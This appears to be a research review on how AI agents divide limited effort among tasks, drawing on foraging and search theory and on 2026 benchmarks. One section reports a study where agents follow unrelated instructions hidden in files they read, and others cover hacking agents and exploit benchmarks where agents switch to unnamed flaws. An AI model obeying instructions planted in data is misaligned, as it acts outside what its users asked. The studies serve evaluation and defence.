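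An agent also learns from failure. Suppose half of the options are solvable, with exponentially distributed solving times that average an hour. The expected points after t hours are still 0.5(1 − e^(−t)), but now the agent can move on as soon as it succeeds. This raises the best time limit for an unsolved option from 0.63 to about 0.86 hours, and the overall rate from 0.27 to 0.30 points per hour. After 0.86 hours without success, the chance that the option is solvable has fallen from 50% to 30%. The agent can then expect to earn 0.30 points per hour by staying, which only matches its overall average, so it should leave.

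The simple rule closest to the best policy depends on how much the patches differ. According to Green, a forager should leave after a set number of finds if all patches hold the same number of prey, and after a set time without a find if the numbers vary a great deal. Kilpatrick and El Hady (2026), in *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging*, calculate that the better rule changes from counting to timing when richness varies by more than about a quarter. Bugs vary far more than that, which favours a rule such as abandoning a bug after a set number of tokens without progress.

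Real foragers may mix the rules. Stephens describes an experiment by Kamil, Yoerg and Clements in which blue jays fed from a patch that always ran out after the same number of prey. Counting prey would have been the best rule, but the birds combined it with leaving after a run of bad luck. This protects them if the patch changes, because a bird that only counted would miss any extra food. Timing the gaps between prey without counting might make a bird leave too early.

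### Why foragers overstay

Animals and people often stay in a patch longer than the theorem recommends. Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) found in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* that trained AI agents do too. The agents moved around a small two-dimensional world with two patches, whose payoff shrank with every step spent inside. After training the agents with rewards, the researchers tested them with the patches 3, 5, 7 and 9 squares apart and compared their stays with the theorem's optimum.

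Both kinds of agent that learned the task tended to overstay. DreamerV2, which learns to predict how its world will change, stayed close to the optimum but exceeded it in at least three of the four layouts. PPO, which learns by trial and error without such predictions, overstayed far more, and stayed longest on average in the layout where it should have left soonest. The researchers attribute DreamerV2's better timing to its ability to predict, but they compared only one algorithm of each kind and did not tune either. Both are also small game-playing systems, so the result doesn't show how a language model would behave on a hard bug.

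An agent can stay too long on one option because it underestimates the alternatives. In the earlier example, an agent that believed it could earn only 0.15 points per hour elsewhere would stay for 1.2 hours instead of 0.63. Its actual scoring rate would fall by about 9%, and if it rarely left, it would have few chances to discover its mistake.

Impatience could have the same effect. Stephens describes experiments in which animals chose a small reward soon over a larger one later, even when waiting would have earned them more. A forager earns nothing while it travels between patches, so one that heavily discounts later rewards will put off leaving. Stephens doubts the usual explanation for this impatience, that animals expect to be interrupted, because none of the experiments included interruptions.

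Kilpatrick and El Hady, however, cite laboratory work in which overstaying can result from rational inference about an environment the forager does not yet understand. A forager that has met few patches can't be sure that the next will be better. In their own model, a forager trying to learn what share of patches are rich should leave even a rich patch early, because only new patches add to that knowledge. To judge whether an agent overstayed, a tester therefore needs to know what the agent could have known when it decided to stay.

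### From food to information

In the 1990s, Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center applied both foraging models to people looking for information. In their theory of information foraging, documents are the prey, and collections such as websites or lists of search results are the patches. A reader decides which documents to open and when to try another collection. Readers can't see a document's value before opening it, so they judge it by cues such as its title or the text of a link. Pirolli and Card called these cues information scent.

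An agent choosing from a menu also depends on scent, because it may see only a crash log, a file name or a one-line description before deciding where to spend its budget. An attractive distractor has a strong scent but low value for that agent.

### Settling for good enough

Economists traditionally assumed that people know their options and can calculate which is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon questioned whether anyone has that much knowledge or computational skill. He proposed that a person instead sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches it. For example, a person selling a house might decide to accept any offer of at least $15,000. The seller would then take an offer of $16,000 if it came before one of $25,000. Simon called this satisficing in a 1956 article.

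Written as a rule, if vᵢ is the value of the i-th option examined and a is the aspiration level, the searcher takes the first option for which

vᵢ ≥ a

For example, an agent would judge its chances of fixing three bugs to be 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and it takes the first one it reads that is at least 0.5. If it reads them in that order, it works on the second bug and never sees the third. If the tester reverses the list, it works on the 0.9 bug. If the order is random, it picks the 0.6 bug half the time and the 0.9 bug half the time, so its average chance of success is 0.75.

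If an agent satisfices, the order of the options in a test should affect which one it picks. The effect of adding an option should also depend on its quality and position, and a mediocre option near the top should do more harm than a hopeless one. A bug worth 0.2 adds only reading time, because the agent will reject it. A bug worth 0.55 is acceptable, so in a random order the agent will now take each of the three acceptable bugs a third of the time, and its average falls to 0.68. The same bug would do no harm at the bottom of the list, below the other acceptable bugs.

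*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) tested the model with students at New York University. Each option was a sum of money written in words as a string of additions and subtractions, so the students had to do arithmetic to find its value. They chose from 10, 20 or 40 options and were paid the value of some of their choices. With no time limit, 22 students making 657 choices missed the best option 38% of the time and gave up 17% of the available money. The share of choices that missed the best option ranged from 7% with 10 simple options to 65% with 40 complicated ones.

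These failures could have come from bad arithmetic or from stopping early. To separate the two, the researchers ran a version with 76 students in which the option that counted was the one a student had selected at a random moment. This gave students a reason to keep their current favourite selected, so their selections showed how their favourite changed over time. They nearly always switched to a more valuable option, as they would if they worked out the sums correctly, one at a time. Most stopped early if and only if they had found something above a certain value. An alternative model, in which students examined everything but miscalculated, did not fit the data.

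Students stopped at a higher level when they had more options. A searcher who knew the distribution of prizes and weighed the effort of each calculation would use the same level for 10 options as for 40, so the students were not finely optimising. Reading order also affected earnings, as students who worked from the top of the screen to the bottom did badly when the good options were at the bottom.

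Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes while they chose under a time limit. Participants were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, but they looked more often at certain parts of the display, which biased their choices.

Testers can look for satisficing in an agent's transcripts using two checks from *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017). A satisficer should choose the last option it looked at, unless it has examined everything. It should also become more likely to stop searching as the best option it has found improves. These checks matter because an order effect alone doesn't show satisficing. GPT-4.1 Nano's strong preference for the first product in a shop could come from a low aspiration level or from a habit of taking whatever is listed first.

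### Why a long shot can come first

A satisficer takes options in whatever order it meets them. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) works out the best order for a searcher who can choose the order. The searcher, called Pandora, faces closed boxes containing prizes of unknown value. She knows the odds for each box, pays a cost c to open one, and at the end keeps only the best prize found.

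Each box gets a score z, its reservation price, which solves

c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

Here x is the prize and E is the average over its possible values. The right side is the average amount by which the box would improve on a prize of z already in hand, so at that value of z, opening the box is just worth its cost. The best policy is to open boxes in order of z, highest first, and stop when the best prize found exceeds the z of every unopened box.

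Suppose trying either of two options takes effort worth 0.1 points, and let z be the payoff already in hand at which an option is only just worth trying. The first option has a 20% chance of earning 1 point, so 0.1 = 0.2(1 − z) and z = 0.50. The second has a 90% chance of earning 0.6 points, so 0.1 = 0.9(0.6 − z) and z = 0.49. The agent should start with the first option because its z is higher, although its average payoff is 0.20 points and the second's is 0.54.

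The agent should try the long shot first because if it succeeds, the agent has a full point and can stop, and if it fails, the safe option is still available. An agent that starts with the safe option will usually earn 0.6 and then find the long shot no longer worth trying. The advantage here is tiny, 0.452 against 0.450 after search costs, so neither order would be a serious mistake. Trying a risky option first is therefore not in itself misallocation.

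The better starting option is clearer in Weitzman's own example. A company can develop either or both of two technologies, but will use only one. The first costs 15 and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. The second costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) leaves out interest and gives z values of 70 for the first and 140 for the second. Starting with the second technology is worth 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with the first. Yet the first is more valuable on its own, worth 62.5 on average compared with 28 for the second. So the order in which an agent tries options doesn't show which one it considers most valuable.

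Most agent tests give the same mark for any full success, so the formula reduces to z = R − c/p, where R is the mark, c the budget an attempt uses and p the chance of success. The agent should start with the option that has the highest chance of success per unit of budget. An unlikely option can still come first, but only if trying it uses little budget. With a full mark of 1, an option with a 20% chance of success and c = 0.05 (z = 0.75) ranks above one with a 60% chance and c = 0.2 (z = 0.67). The agent should leave a harder bug until after an easier one if it takes as much budget to attempt and earns no more.

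To use the formula, a tester has to express effort in points, and the marginal value theorem provides a way to convert time into points. If an agent can earn 0.27 points per hour elsewhere, it gives up about 0.1 points by spending 22 minutes on an option.

Weitzman's boxes must also be opened in full, whereas an agent can take a quick look and back out. Beyhaghi and Cai describe an extension by Kleinberg and colleagues in which inspection happens in stages. Each box gets a new z after every stage, and the searcher always works on the box with the highest current z. Suppose the long shot in the first example begins with a quick check, like the locksmith's first five minutes on the grey safe. The check costs 0.02 and finds a way in 25% of the time. Finishing the job then costs 0.08 and succeeds 80% of the time. The overall chance of success is still 20%, but z rises from 0.50 to 0.80 because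 the agent usually stops after the check. If the check finds a way in, z rises to 0.90. If it doesn't, the agent should drop the option at once.

### Four errors that lower the score

Misallocated effort can come from at least four errors, which the models help to tell apart.

| Error | What the agent does | Sign in the transcripts or results |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong estimate of value | Ranks the options by mistaken expectations | It starts on a poor option wherever that option is listed |
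| Staying too long | Keeps working after the option has stopped paying | Long stretches without progress while better options remain |
| Stopping too soon | Settles for little, or gives up early | It ends the trial with unused budget and promising options unopened |
| Following presentation order | Takes options as they come | Its choice changes when the tester shuffles the menu |

An agent may wrongly believe that a bug is exploitable, or it may be right about the bug but wrong that it can exploit it. Both errors lead the agent to choose the same option, but better information about the bug would correct only the first.

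In the earlier example of the weak agent with 100 actions, the first error, a false start of 10 actions on A, loses the agent 0.018 points, and the second, staying there for another 70, loses a further 0.127. Training the agent to rank bugs better would prevent both losses, but training it to give up sooner would recover most of the points even if its ranking didn't improve.

The errors can also cause each other. If an agent overestimates A, a long stay there may be a sensible response to a bad estimate. An agent with a low aspiration level stops too soon and accepts one of the first options it reads, so shuffling the menu would change its choice, but the remedy is to make it look further.

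In the Firefox test, agents converged on the same two bugs from 50 different starting points, so following presentation order is the least likely of the four explanations. Anthropic's hypothesis about Sonnet 4.6 is consistent with the model misjudging its own ability, but also with it making a reasonable first attempt on a tempting bug and then staying too long.

### Where agent tests break the assumptions

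The foraging models suit tests that add up every success, while Weitzman's model suits tests that count only the best result. In both, the searcher can continue as long as searching is worthwhile, but an agent has a fixed budget.

A deadline can reverse the advice about when to leave an option. In the example where an agent should leave each option after 0.63 hours, an agent with exactly one hour in total expects 0.316 points if it stays on one option throughout. If it leaves after 0.63 hours and spends 0.25 hours switching, it has 0.12 hours left for the second option and expects 0.290 points in all. Even the best split between two options yields 0.313. An agent that seems stubborn near the end of a trial can therefore be acting correctly. A deadline can also reverse the order that Weitzman's rule recommends. If there is time for only one of the two options that cost 0.1, the safe one is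 worth 0.44 after costs and the long shot 0.10.

All-or-nothing grading changes how much risk an agent should take. The foraging models maximise average reward, but an agent that must reach a pass mark should maximise its chance of reaching it. Consider a safe plan that always earns 2 points and a risky one that earns 0 or 4 with equal probability. If the pass mark is 1, the safe plan always passes and the risky one passes half the time. If the pass mark is 3, only the risky plan can pass. Stephens describes experiments by Caraco and colleagues in which small birds called juncos behaved this way, preferring a fixed reward when they had enough food and a variable one when they were running short. A tester who judges an agent's gambles should first check what the agent was told about the grading.

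The models also assume that the searcher knows its odds. An agent starts each trial afresh, so it can't learn from earlier trials that it succeeds on bug A only 2% of the time, even when the tester has a hundred results showing this. The best policy given known success rates is therefore an upper limit on what the agent could have achieved, and some of the shortfall comes from missing information that the agent could not have worked out within the trial. Weitzman's approach, which ranks options by a reservation price, still works under some uncertainty of this kind. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that it remains optimal for a large class of searchers who learn the odds as they go.

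Choosing what to try is harder when the result of one attempt changes the odds of another. Suppose an agent has time for two attempts, with a 50% chance of success on each of bugs A1 and A2 and a 40% chance on bug C. If the results are independent, the agent should try A1 and then A2, for a 75% chance of at least one success. But if A1 and A2 need the same trick, a failure on one means a failure on the other, and trying both gives only a 50% chance. The agent should then try A1 and C, for a 70% chance. An option with poor odds can also be worth trying early because of what its result reveals about the others. Weitzman expected that, other things being equal, it would be better to open such an informative box first, but found no simple rule for how much better.

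Later work suggests there may be no such rule. Beyhaghi and Cai report a proof by Chawla and colleagues that, when prizes can be correlated in any way, no computationally efficient policy can guarantee even a fixed fraction of what the best predetermined order would earn. When there are few bugs, a tester who has measured how results on them are related can still compare every order by computer, since five bugs have only 120 orders. Fifty bugs have far too many orders to check, so the tester can at best compare the agent with other reasonable policies.

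## Evidence that agents misallocate effort they could have used well

To show that an agent misallocated its budget, a tester has to know how well the same agent could have done with it. The most thorough attempt so far is a 2026 experiment that tests each model on single problems and then on six at once under a shared budget. It limits the budget but doesn't make any option especially tempting. Two other experiments plant a tempting option, but taking it leaves the agent worse off in only one of them. None of the experiments in this section removes tempting options and runs the same agent again, as Anthropic did with Firefox.

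### Six problems under one budget

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 300 problems each from competition mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning, and grouped them into sets of six. Each set has three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one, in random order and without difficulty labels. A model sees all six at once and earns a point for each correct answer.

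Each model's budget for a set is 20% or 80% of what it used on that set when it had no limit. The budget is measured in tokens when the model has no tools, and in actions such as compiling or running a program when it does. Reasoning and writing down answers don't count toward the action budget.

The researchers also gave each model every problem on its own, at five budgets ranging from 5% to 80% of its natural use on a full set, with five runs at each. This gives an assigned success rate, s, for every problem at every level of effort. The best-allocation score for a set is the largest possible value of

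s₁(b₁) + s₂(b₂) + … + s₆(b₆)

where b₁ to b₆ are the budgets for the six problems. Any of them can be zero, and together they can't exceed the shared budget. With six choices for each problem, there are 46,656 combinations, and the researchers checked them all.

They compared this score with the real one in 72 cases, covering six models, three subjects and two budgets, with and without tools. The best-allocation score was higher in 71 cases and equal in the other. Without tools, the models solved an average of 2.3 problems out of six, compared with a best-allocation score of 3.5. The gap varied widely, as these examples show.

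| Model and subject | Budget for all six problems | Real score | Best-allocation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max, mathematics | 8,317 tokens (20%) | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, programming | 16,800 tokens (20%) | 1.38 | 3.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, mathematics | 1 action (20%) | 4.46 | 4.46 |
| GPT-5.5, abstract reasoning | 2 actions (20%) | 1.80 | 4.92 |
| GPT-5.5, abstract reasoning | 6 actions (80%) | 4.72 | 5.24 |
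| Hy-3, abstract reasoning | 8 actions (80%) | 0.80 | 4.32 |

We can't learn much from some of the budgets because they are too small. Claude Opus 4.8 solved more than four mathematics problems with a single action that counted against its budget, presumably because it could solve them mostly by reasoning. In the version without tools, GPT-5.5 had 36 tokens for six abstract reasoning problems at the 20% level, partly because the researchers had turned off its extended reasoning when they measured how many tokens it naturally used.

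### How much of the gap is hindsight

Lucky runs inflate the best-allocation score, because it uses the same five runs to choose a budget for each problem and to score the result. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 50% on a problem at each of three available budgets. With five runs at each, the highest of the three measured rates will average 68%, so the problem will add an average of 0.68 points to the score instead of 0.50.

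Problems that a model always or never solves don't cause this error, so the average inflation is probably well below 18 points per problem. The measured gap without tools is about 19 points per problem, so luck probably explains some of it but not all. Still, even an agent that started with the best possible division of its budget would usually fall short of this score, so 71 wins out of 72 is less impressive than it sounds. Choosing the allocation on some of the runs and scoring it on the others would remove most of the bias.

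In other respects the best-allocation score is too low. It counts the full budget for a problem as used even when the model finishes early, and it never moves the remainder to another problem, as a real agent could. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the gap as a diagnostic, not a gain the model could be sure of achieving.

The published figures also contain an inconsistency. The smallest allocation to a problem is 5% of natural use, so a 20% budget can cover at most four problems and the score can't exceed 4. But three of the scores for that budget without tools are 4.02, 4.06 and 4.30, which the scoring rule as described can't produce. This is a reason not to rely on small gaps between scores.

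A simpler comparison gives every problem a sixth of the budget. According to the paper's abstract, this equal split beat three of the six models at the 80% level without tools. The results section lists four: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. The correct count is uncertain because the paper presents the underlying scores only in a chart, without exact numbers.

Neither count shows that the models should have split their budgets evenly. In the comparison, a problem earns a full point if any of 25 solo runs solved it within a sixth of the budget. At the 80% level, at least ten of those runs had limits that small. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem in each such run would still get full credit about 65% of the time.

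### Where the effort went

For the runs with tools, ten annotators assigned a main cause to each problem that the best allocation would have given budget to but the model missed. At the 20% budget, four of the six models most often missed problems because they had used the budget on others. This accounted for 42% of misses for GLM-5.2, 59% for Claude Opus 4.8, 66% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Hy-3. At the 80% budget, the most common cause for four models was stopping after partial progress, which accounted for 38% to 67% of their misses. For Qwen3.7-Max, the most common cause at both budgets was starting the problem too late.

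The same model can therefore make opposite mistakes. GPT-5.5 mostly neglected problems when its budget was tight and abandoned them too early when its budget was larger. Teaching it to give up sooner might help when the budget is tight but would make the early abandonment worse. Only one annotator labelled each run, so we don't know how often two would have agreed on the cause.

In one run, DeepSeek-Chat had ten actions for six programming problems and used them all on one. It used five to write and rewrite the program, three to repair file and compilation errors, one to get a version that compiled and one to test it. The program was wrong, and the model scored zero without attempting the other five problems. Given the problems one at a time, it had solved four of those five in as few as two actions each, and had solved the one it failed here in three. Each error needed only a small repair,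 but the model never compared making another repair with starting a different problem, the comparison the marginal value theorem calls for.

Without tools, every model was also less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first at both budgets, although the order was random. An even split would give each problem 16.7% of the output. At the 20% budget, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9%, depending on the model, and the models often ran out of tokens before the end. At the 80% budget, its share was only 16.9% to 23.5%. The waste comes from spending so much on the first problem, not from starting with it, since a model writing a single response has to start somewhere.

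The models might also have done worse because a prompt with six problems is long and confusing. To check this, Wang and colleagues showed two of the models all six problems but told them to solve only one, with the largest solo budget. Accuracy averaged 1.1 points lower than when the models saw the problem alone. The largest drop was 8.3 points, for Qwen3.7-Max on programming with tools. Prompt length seems to explain little of the gap. However, the check used generous budgets, and a long prompt might do more harm when tokens are scarce.

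### Imposing a schedule

Researchers can avoid the problem of hindsight by changing how a model uses its budget and seeing whether its score rises. Wang and colleagues tried this with three models that used tools and had the 20% budget. Under the coverage rule, a model had to take one action that used some of its budget on every problem before it could take a second on any of them. A stricter version also limited how often the model could recheck an unchanged answer.

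| Model | Subject | Actions | Own choices | Coverage rule | Coverage and recheck limit | Best-allocation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Mathematics | 2 | 4.48 | 4.56 | 4.90 | 5.28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Programming | 7 | 2.60 | 4.10 | 3.86 | 4.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Abstract reasoning | 2 | 4.36 | 4.32 | 4.72 | 5.06 |
| GLM-5.2 | Mathematics | 3 | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.20 | 4.58 |
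| GLM-5.2 | Programming | 7 | 2.02 | 2.92 | 2.66 | 3.90 |
| GLM-5.2 | Abstract reasoning | 2 | 3.78 | 4.10 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| Hy-3 | Mathematics | 2 | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.58 | 3.38 |
| Hy-3 | Programming | 8 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.36 | 3.00 |
| Hy-3 | Abstract reasoning | 2 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 3.14 |

The coverage rule raised every model's programming score. In real runs with the same budget, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose from 2.60 to 4.10, closing about two thirds of the gap to its best-allocation score. This is the study's strongest evidence that a model had been wasting effort it could have used well.

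Results were mixed in the other subjects, and Hy-3's score on abstract reasoning fell by more than half. Wang and colleagues think feedback explains the difference, because a program that fails to compile or fails a test gives the model some indication of where more work would help, while a quick check on a mathematics problem often doesn't. Another possible explanation is the size of the budgets. Two or three actions, unlike seven or eight, are too few to try all six problems once, so in mathematics and abstract reasoning the coverage rule did little more than forbid a second action on the same problem.

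### Does general capability predict good allocation?

Wang and colleagues tested whether the share of the best-allocation score that a model lost was correlated with its rating on an Epoch AI index that combines more than fifty benchmarks. None of their twelve comparisons showed a significant correlation, and they concluded that general capability doesn't predict how well a model spends a shared budget. Models within two points of each other on the index differed by up to 60.6 percentage points in the share they lost.

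However, the analysis covers only five models, so only a perfect match between the two rankings would have been significant at the usual 5% level. The average correlation was −0.29, which would mean that more capable models waste slightly less, but it could easily be due to chance. Capability and allocation may therefore be related even though the analysis did not detect it.

### Hacking agents that commit too early

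Penetration testers look for weaknesses in a computer system by attacking it with the owner's permission. They must choose among many possible routes without knowing which will work. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) read the transcripts of 200 failed runs by five AI agents built for this work.

Deng and colleagues attribute 42% of the failures to missing tools or knowledge and 58% to poor planning or losing track of the task. The second group includes forgetting earlier findings (18% of all failures), committing to one route too early (16%), balancing exploration and attack poorly (12%) and failing to link steps into a chain (12%). They trace all four to agents' inability to judge how difficult a route is while they are working on it. This explanation fits premature commitment well, but an agent that forgets a password it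 found an hour earlier hasn't obviously misjudged any difficulty. Only premature commitment and the poor balance between exploration and attack, which together make up 28% of the failures, are clearly about how the agents divided their effort.

Deng and colleagues then built an agent, PentestGPT v2, that estimates the difficulty of each route as

D = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

H is the estimated number of steps left, scaled from 0 to 1 across the open routes. E is the strength of the evidence that the route will work. C is the share of the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) already in use, and S is the success rate on the route so far. The agent gathers more information when a route's difficulty is above 0.6 and attacks when it is below 0.3. Between those values, the model decides. The agent drops a route if its difficulty stays above 0.8 after three attempts.

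The paper's introduction reports that adding difficulty estimates cut planning failures from 58% to 27% and left tool failures unchanged at 42%. It gives no method or table for this result. The new figures can't be shares of all failures, because they don't add up to 100%. They would make sense if the agents had repeated the same 200 attempts and succeeded in 62, but the paper doesn't describe such a test.

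The component tests are better documented. With GPT-5.2 as the model, adding the new planner raised the success rate on 104 web-hacking tasks from 68% to 77%, and the number of successes on 13 more realistic machines from nine to eleven. The planner combines difficulty estimates with a new way of searching through routes, so these gains can't be attributed to the estimates alone. In a tuning experiment, the agent completed 68.4% of subtasks with no penalty for difficult routes, 73.8% with a penalty, and 69.8% when that penalty was doubled. The researchers chose the penalty using the same data, so the result for the best setting is probably overstated.

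The transcripts show that leaving a route sooner can help or hurt. The original PentestGPT followed a route for an average of 12.4 steps before switching, compared with 5.1 for the new agent. On one machine, the original obtained an encrypted password and failed 47 times to crack it, without considering a flaw in the login page that made cracking unnecessary. The new agent gave up on cracking and found the flaw. But on another machine, the only one of the 13 it never broke into, the new agent needed to attack an undocumented network protocol and dropped that route after three failures. It couldn't tell from its difficulty score whether a route was hopeless or needed a new idea.

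These tempting routes were already part of the machines, and Deng and colleagues didn't add or remove any. Their study therefore shows that agents commit to bad routes, but it doesn't measure how much any particular route lowered a score.

Rani and colleagues run 40 web services side by side, but their reported runs don't offer a more direct test of how agents allocate effort. The harness queues every service the agent discovers and assigns each one its own team of agents with its own fixed budget. Time spent on one service therefore takes nothing from the others, and the harness does much of the triage.

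The results do show that models differ in how readily they submit a doubtful answer. Gemini 3 Pro submitted 13 flags, 11 of them correct, while DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted eight and GPT-5.2 seven, all correct. The paper's text also reports perfect precision for Claude Opus 4.5, but its table lists one wrong flag out of eight, a precision of 87.5%. Showing misallocation would require comparing these scores with those of the same agents working under one shared budget, or on the same services one at a time.

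### What makes an option tempting

Terminal agents often have to find instructions in the files they are working on, and some of those instructions have nothing to do with the job. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) adapted 89 Terminal-Bench tasks to study this. They removed a necessary detail from each task's instructions and hid it in something the agent would naturally read, such as a source file. They put an unrelated instruction next to it, for example to save the operating system's kernel version to a file.

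Being able to solve the original tasks didn't keep agents from following the unrelated instruction. GPT-5.5 solved 73% of the original tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 70%. But when the unrelated instruction appeared, GPT-5.5 followed it in 73% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 6%.

MiniMax-M2.7, an open-weight model, followed the instruction 12% of the time when its wording was generic, 32% when it matched the surrounding files and 50% when it resembled the task itself. Placing the useful detail beside the instruction also raised the rate, by 9 to 19 percentage points in the two open-weight models tested this way. If agents treat options in the same way, a bug could become more tempting because its report sits next to something useful.

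Following the instruction earned nothing but didn't interfere with the main task. The experiment therefore measures how strongly the instruction attracts an agent, not how many points the agent loses by following it.

*ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tests whether agents spend a limited budget on tempting problems that are worth little. An agent receives 60 numerical problems one at a time, drawn from eight types, and can build only three tools. Each tool earns a point for the current problem and for every later one of the same type. Three types are common, with about 17 problems each, while the other five are traps that appear about twice each. In every sequence, at least one of the first three problems is a trap. Building a tool for a trap instead of a common type loses about 15 of the roughly 51 available points, so the agent should wait until a type recurs before building a tool for it.

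The researchers presented the same sequences in four ways. In the simplest, the problems were coloured balls and the agent only had to say which colours to keep. In the most demanding, it had to write working scripts. The table shows how often the models committed to a type the first time they saw it.

| Model | Coloured balls | Real problems, no code | Code required but not checked | Working scripts |
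|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

All four models usually waited when they were choosing balls, and their transcripts show that they understood why. But when they had to write scripts, they almost always started on the current task. The best strategy was the same in every version, so they failed to use a strategy they already understood. A tester can't rely on asking an agent how it would divide its budget, because the agent may do something different once it starts working.

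Wang and Xu also trained a smaller model to wait in the version with coloured balls. Its rate of committing at first sight fell from 74% to 6% there, but it got no better at choosing which scripts to write. The experiment uses only 24 sequences and one narrow kind of task. It also has no version without the traps, so it shows that agents fall for them but not how much scores would rise without them.

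### Recognising a lost cause

An agent could avoid many bad options if it recognised when it had no chance of success. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler version of this skill, using 1,036 tasks made impossible by removing a tool that every successful run had used. The researchers told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting. The average rate at which models carried on regardless ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for a small Qwen model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the most tasks in their original form but continued with more than half of the impossible ones.

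A few of those decisions may have been right, since a human check of 283 tasks confirmed only about 94% as impossible. But the agents could see the list of available tools, so judging whether a task was possible should have been fairly easy. With an attractive distractor, the agent would have to judge its own skill, which is harder.

An agent may know that a target is hopeless and keep working on it. In *AGENTIC SELF-AWARENESS*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 64 terminal tasks with a hidden or obvious obstacle, such as a request to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks but met a strict standard for stopping properly in only 26. It had to abandon the task formally, give the correct reason and not invent a result, so some of the shortfall may be procedural.

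Chen and colleagues then used an automated search to find a harness that would make the agent stop when it should. On the terminal tasks used in the search, the agent's score for stopping properly rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. They ran a similar search for customer-service tasks and tested the resulting harness on new ones. The agent was no better at stopping on these, and it completed 9 of 32 feasible tasks, down from 19. With a harness chosen for both stopping and succeeding, it completed 19. These figures come from one run per task, but a drop that large suggests that optimizing an agent only to avoid infeasible tasks may also make it abandon tasks it could have finished.

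## Existing tests that fix the target or give hints

Several 2026 security benchmarks limit an agent's choices by naming the flaw it should work on or hinting at where to look. They offer evidence about follow-through, but none removes choice completely.

Security work on a program has three stages. The agent finds flaws, ranks them by how much effort they deserve, and finishes one by turning it into a working exploit or a repair. Finding creates the menu, ranking is triage, and finishing is follow-through. For a single flaw, the chance of getting through all three stages is

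f × r × s

where f is the chance that the agent finds the flaw, r is the chance that it then commits to it, and s is the assigned success rate. The choice share p is f × r.

If f is 0.8 and r and s are both 0.5, the agent completes the whole task 20% of the time. A test of finding alone would give a score of 80%, and a test that supplied the flaw would give 50%. Neither would show that the agent passes over the flaw half the times it finds it. A tester with all three scores for the same flaws could calculate r by dividing the whole-task score by the product of the other two. *AgentXploit* (2026) has roughly the right design for this. Its benchmark covers 72 real flaws in 12 software projects, with separate modes for analysis alone, exploitation with the flaw supplied, and the whole task.

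### One named flaw at a time

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 known flaws from ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. In each task, the agent receives the source code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to turn that flaw into an exploit and capture a flag. The run counts as a success only if a second AI agent reads its record and judges that the exploit used the named flaw.

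| Model | Flags captured | Successes with the named flaw | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

The instructions named only one flaw, but the programs contained others, and agents sometimes used those instead. GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its 210 flags this way. Wang and colleagues found from the transcripts that agents usually switched because they came across a more useful flaw near the named one. More rarely, an agent decided that the named flaw was a dead end and searched the program for new ones.

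The two measures also give different gaps between models. Mythos Preview captured 16 more flags than GPT-5.5 but had 37 more successes with the named flaw. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, which may have affected either number. GPT-5.4 captured 1.8 times as many flags as Opus 4.6 but had 3.6 times as many successes. GLM-5.1 captured more flags than Opus 4.7 but had fewer successes, although both counts are too small to rank the two.

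The flag count is more relevant to someone worried about attackers, who can use any flaw that works, while the count of successes is more relevant to a defender assessing the danger of one particular flaw. The count of successes may understate the assigned success rate, because an agent that switched to an easier flaw might have been able to exploit the named one. GPT-5.5 succeeded with the named flaw in 13% of tasks. If it could also have done so in every task where it captured the flag another way, the figure would be 23%. There may also have been switching in failed runs, which these counts exclude.

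The judges seem reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 58 successful runs by hand, and a judge built on GPT-5.5 matched their labels on all 58. A judge built on Opus 4.6 matched on 56 and wrongly accepted an exploit of an unrelated flaw in the other two. Only the Opus 4.6 judge graded the Mythos Preview runs, so the count of 157 may be slightly too high. At the same error rate, the true count would be about 152.

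Anthropic has since used a revised set of 869 tasks. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that the judge is always the model being tested. That leaves open whether models are lenient towards their own runs.

### Stopping early on an assigned target

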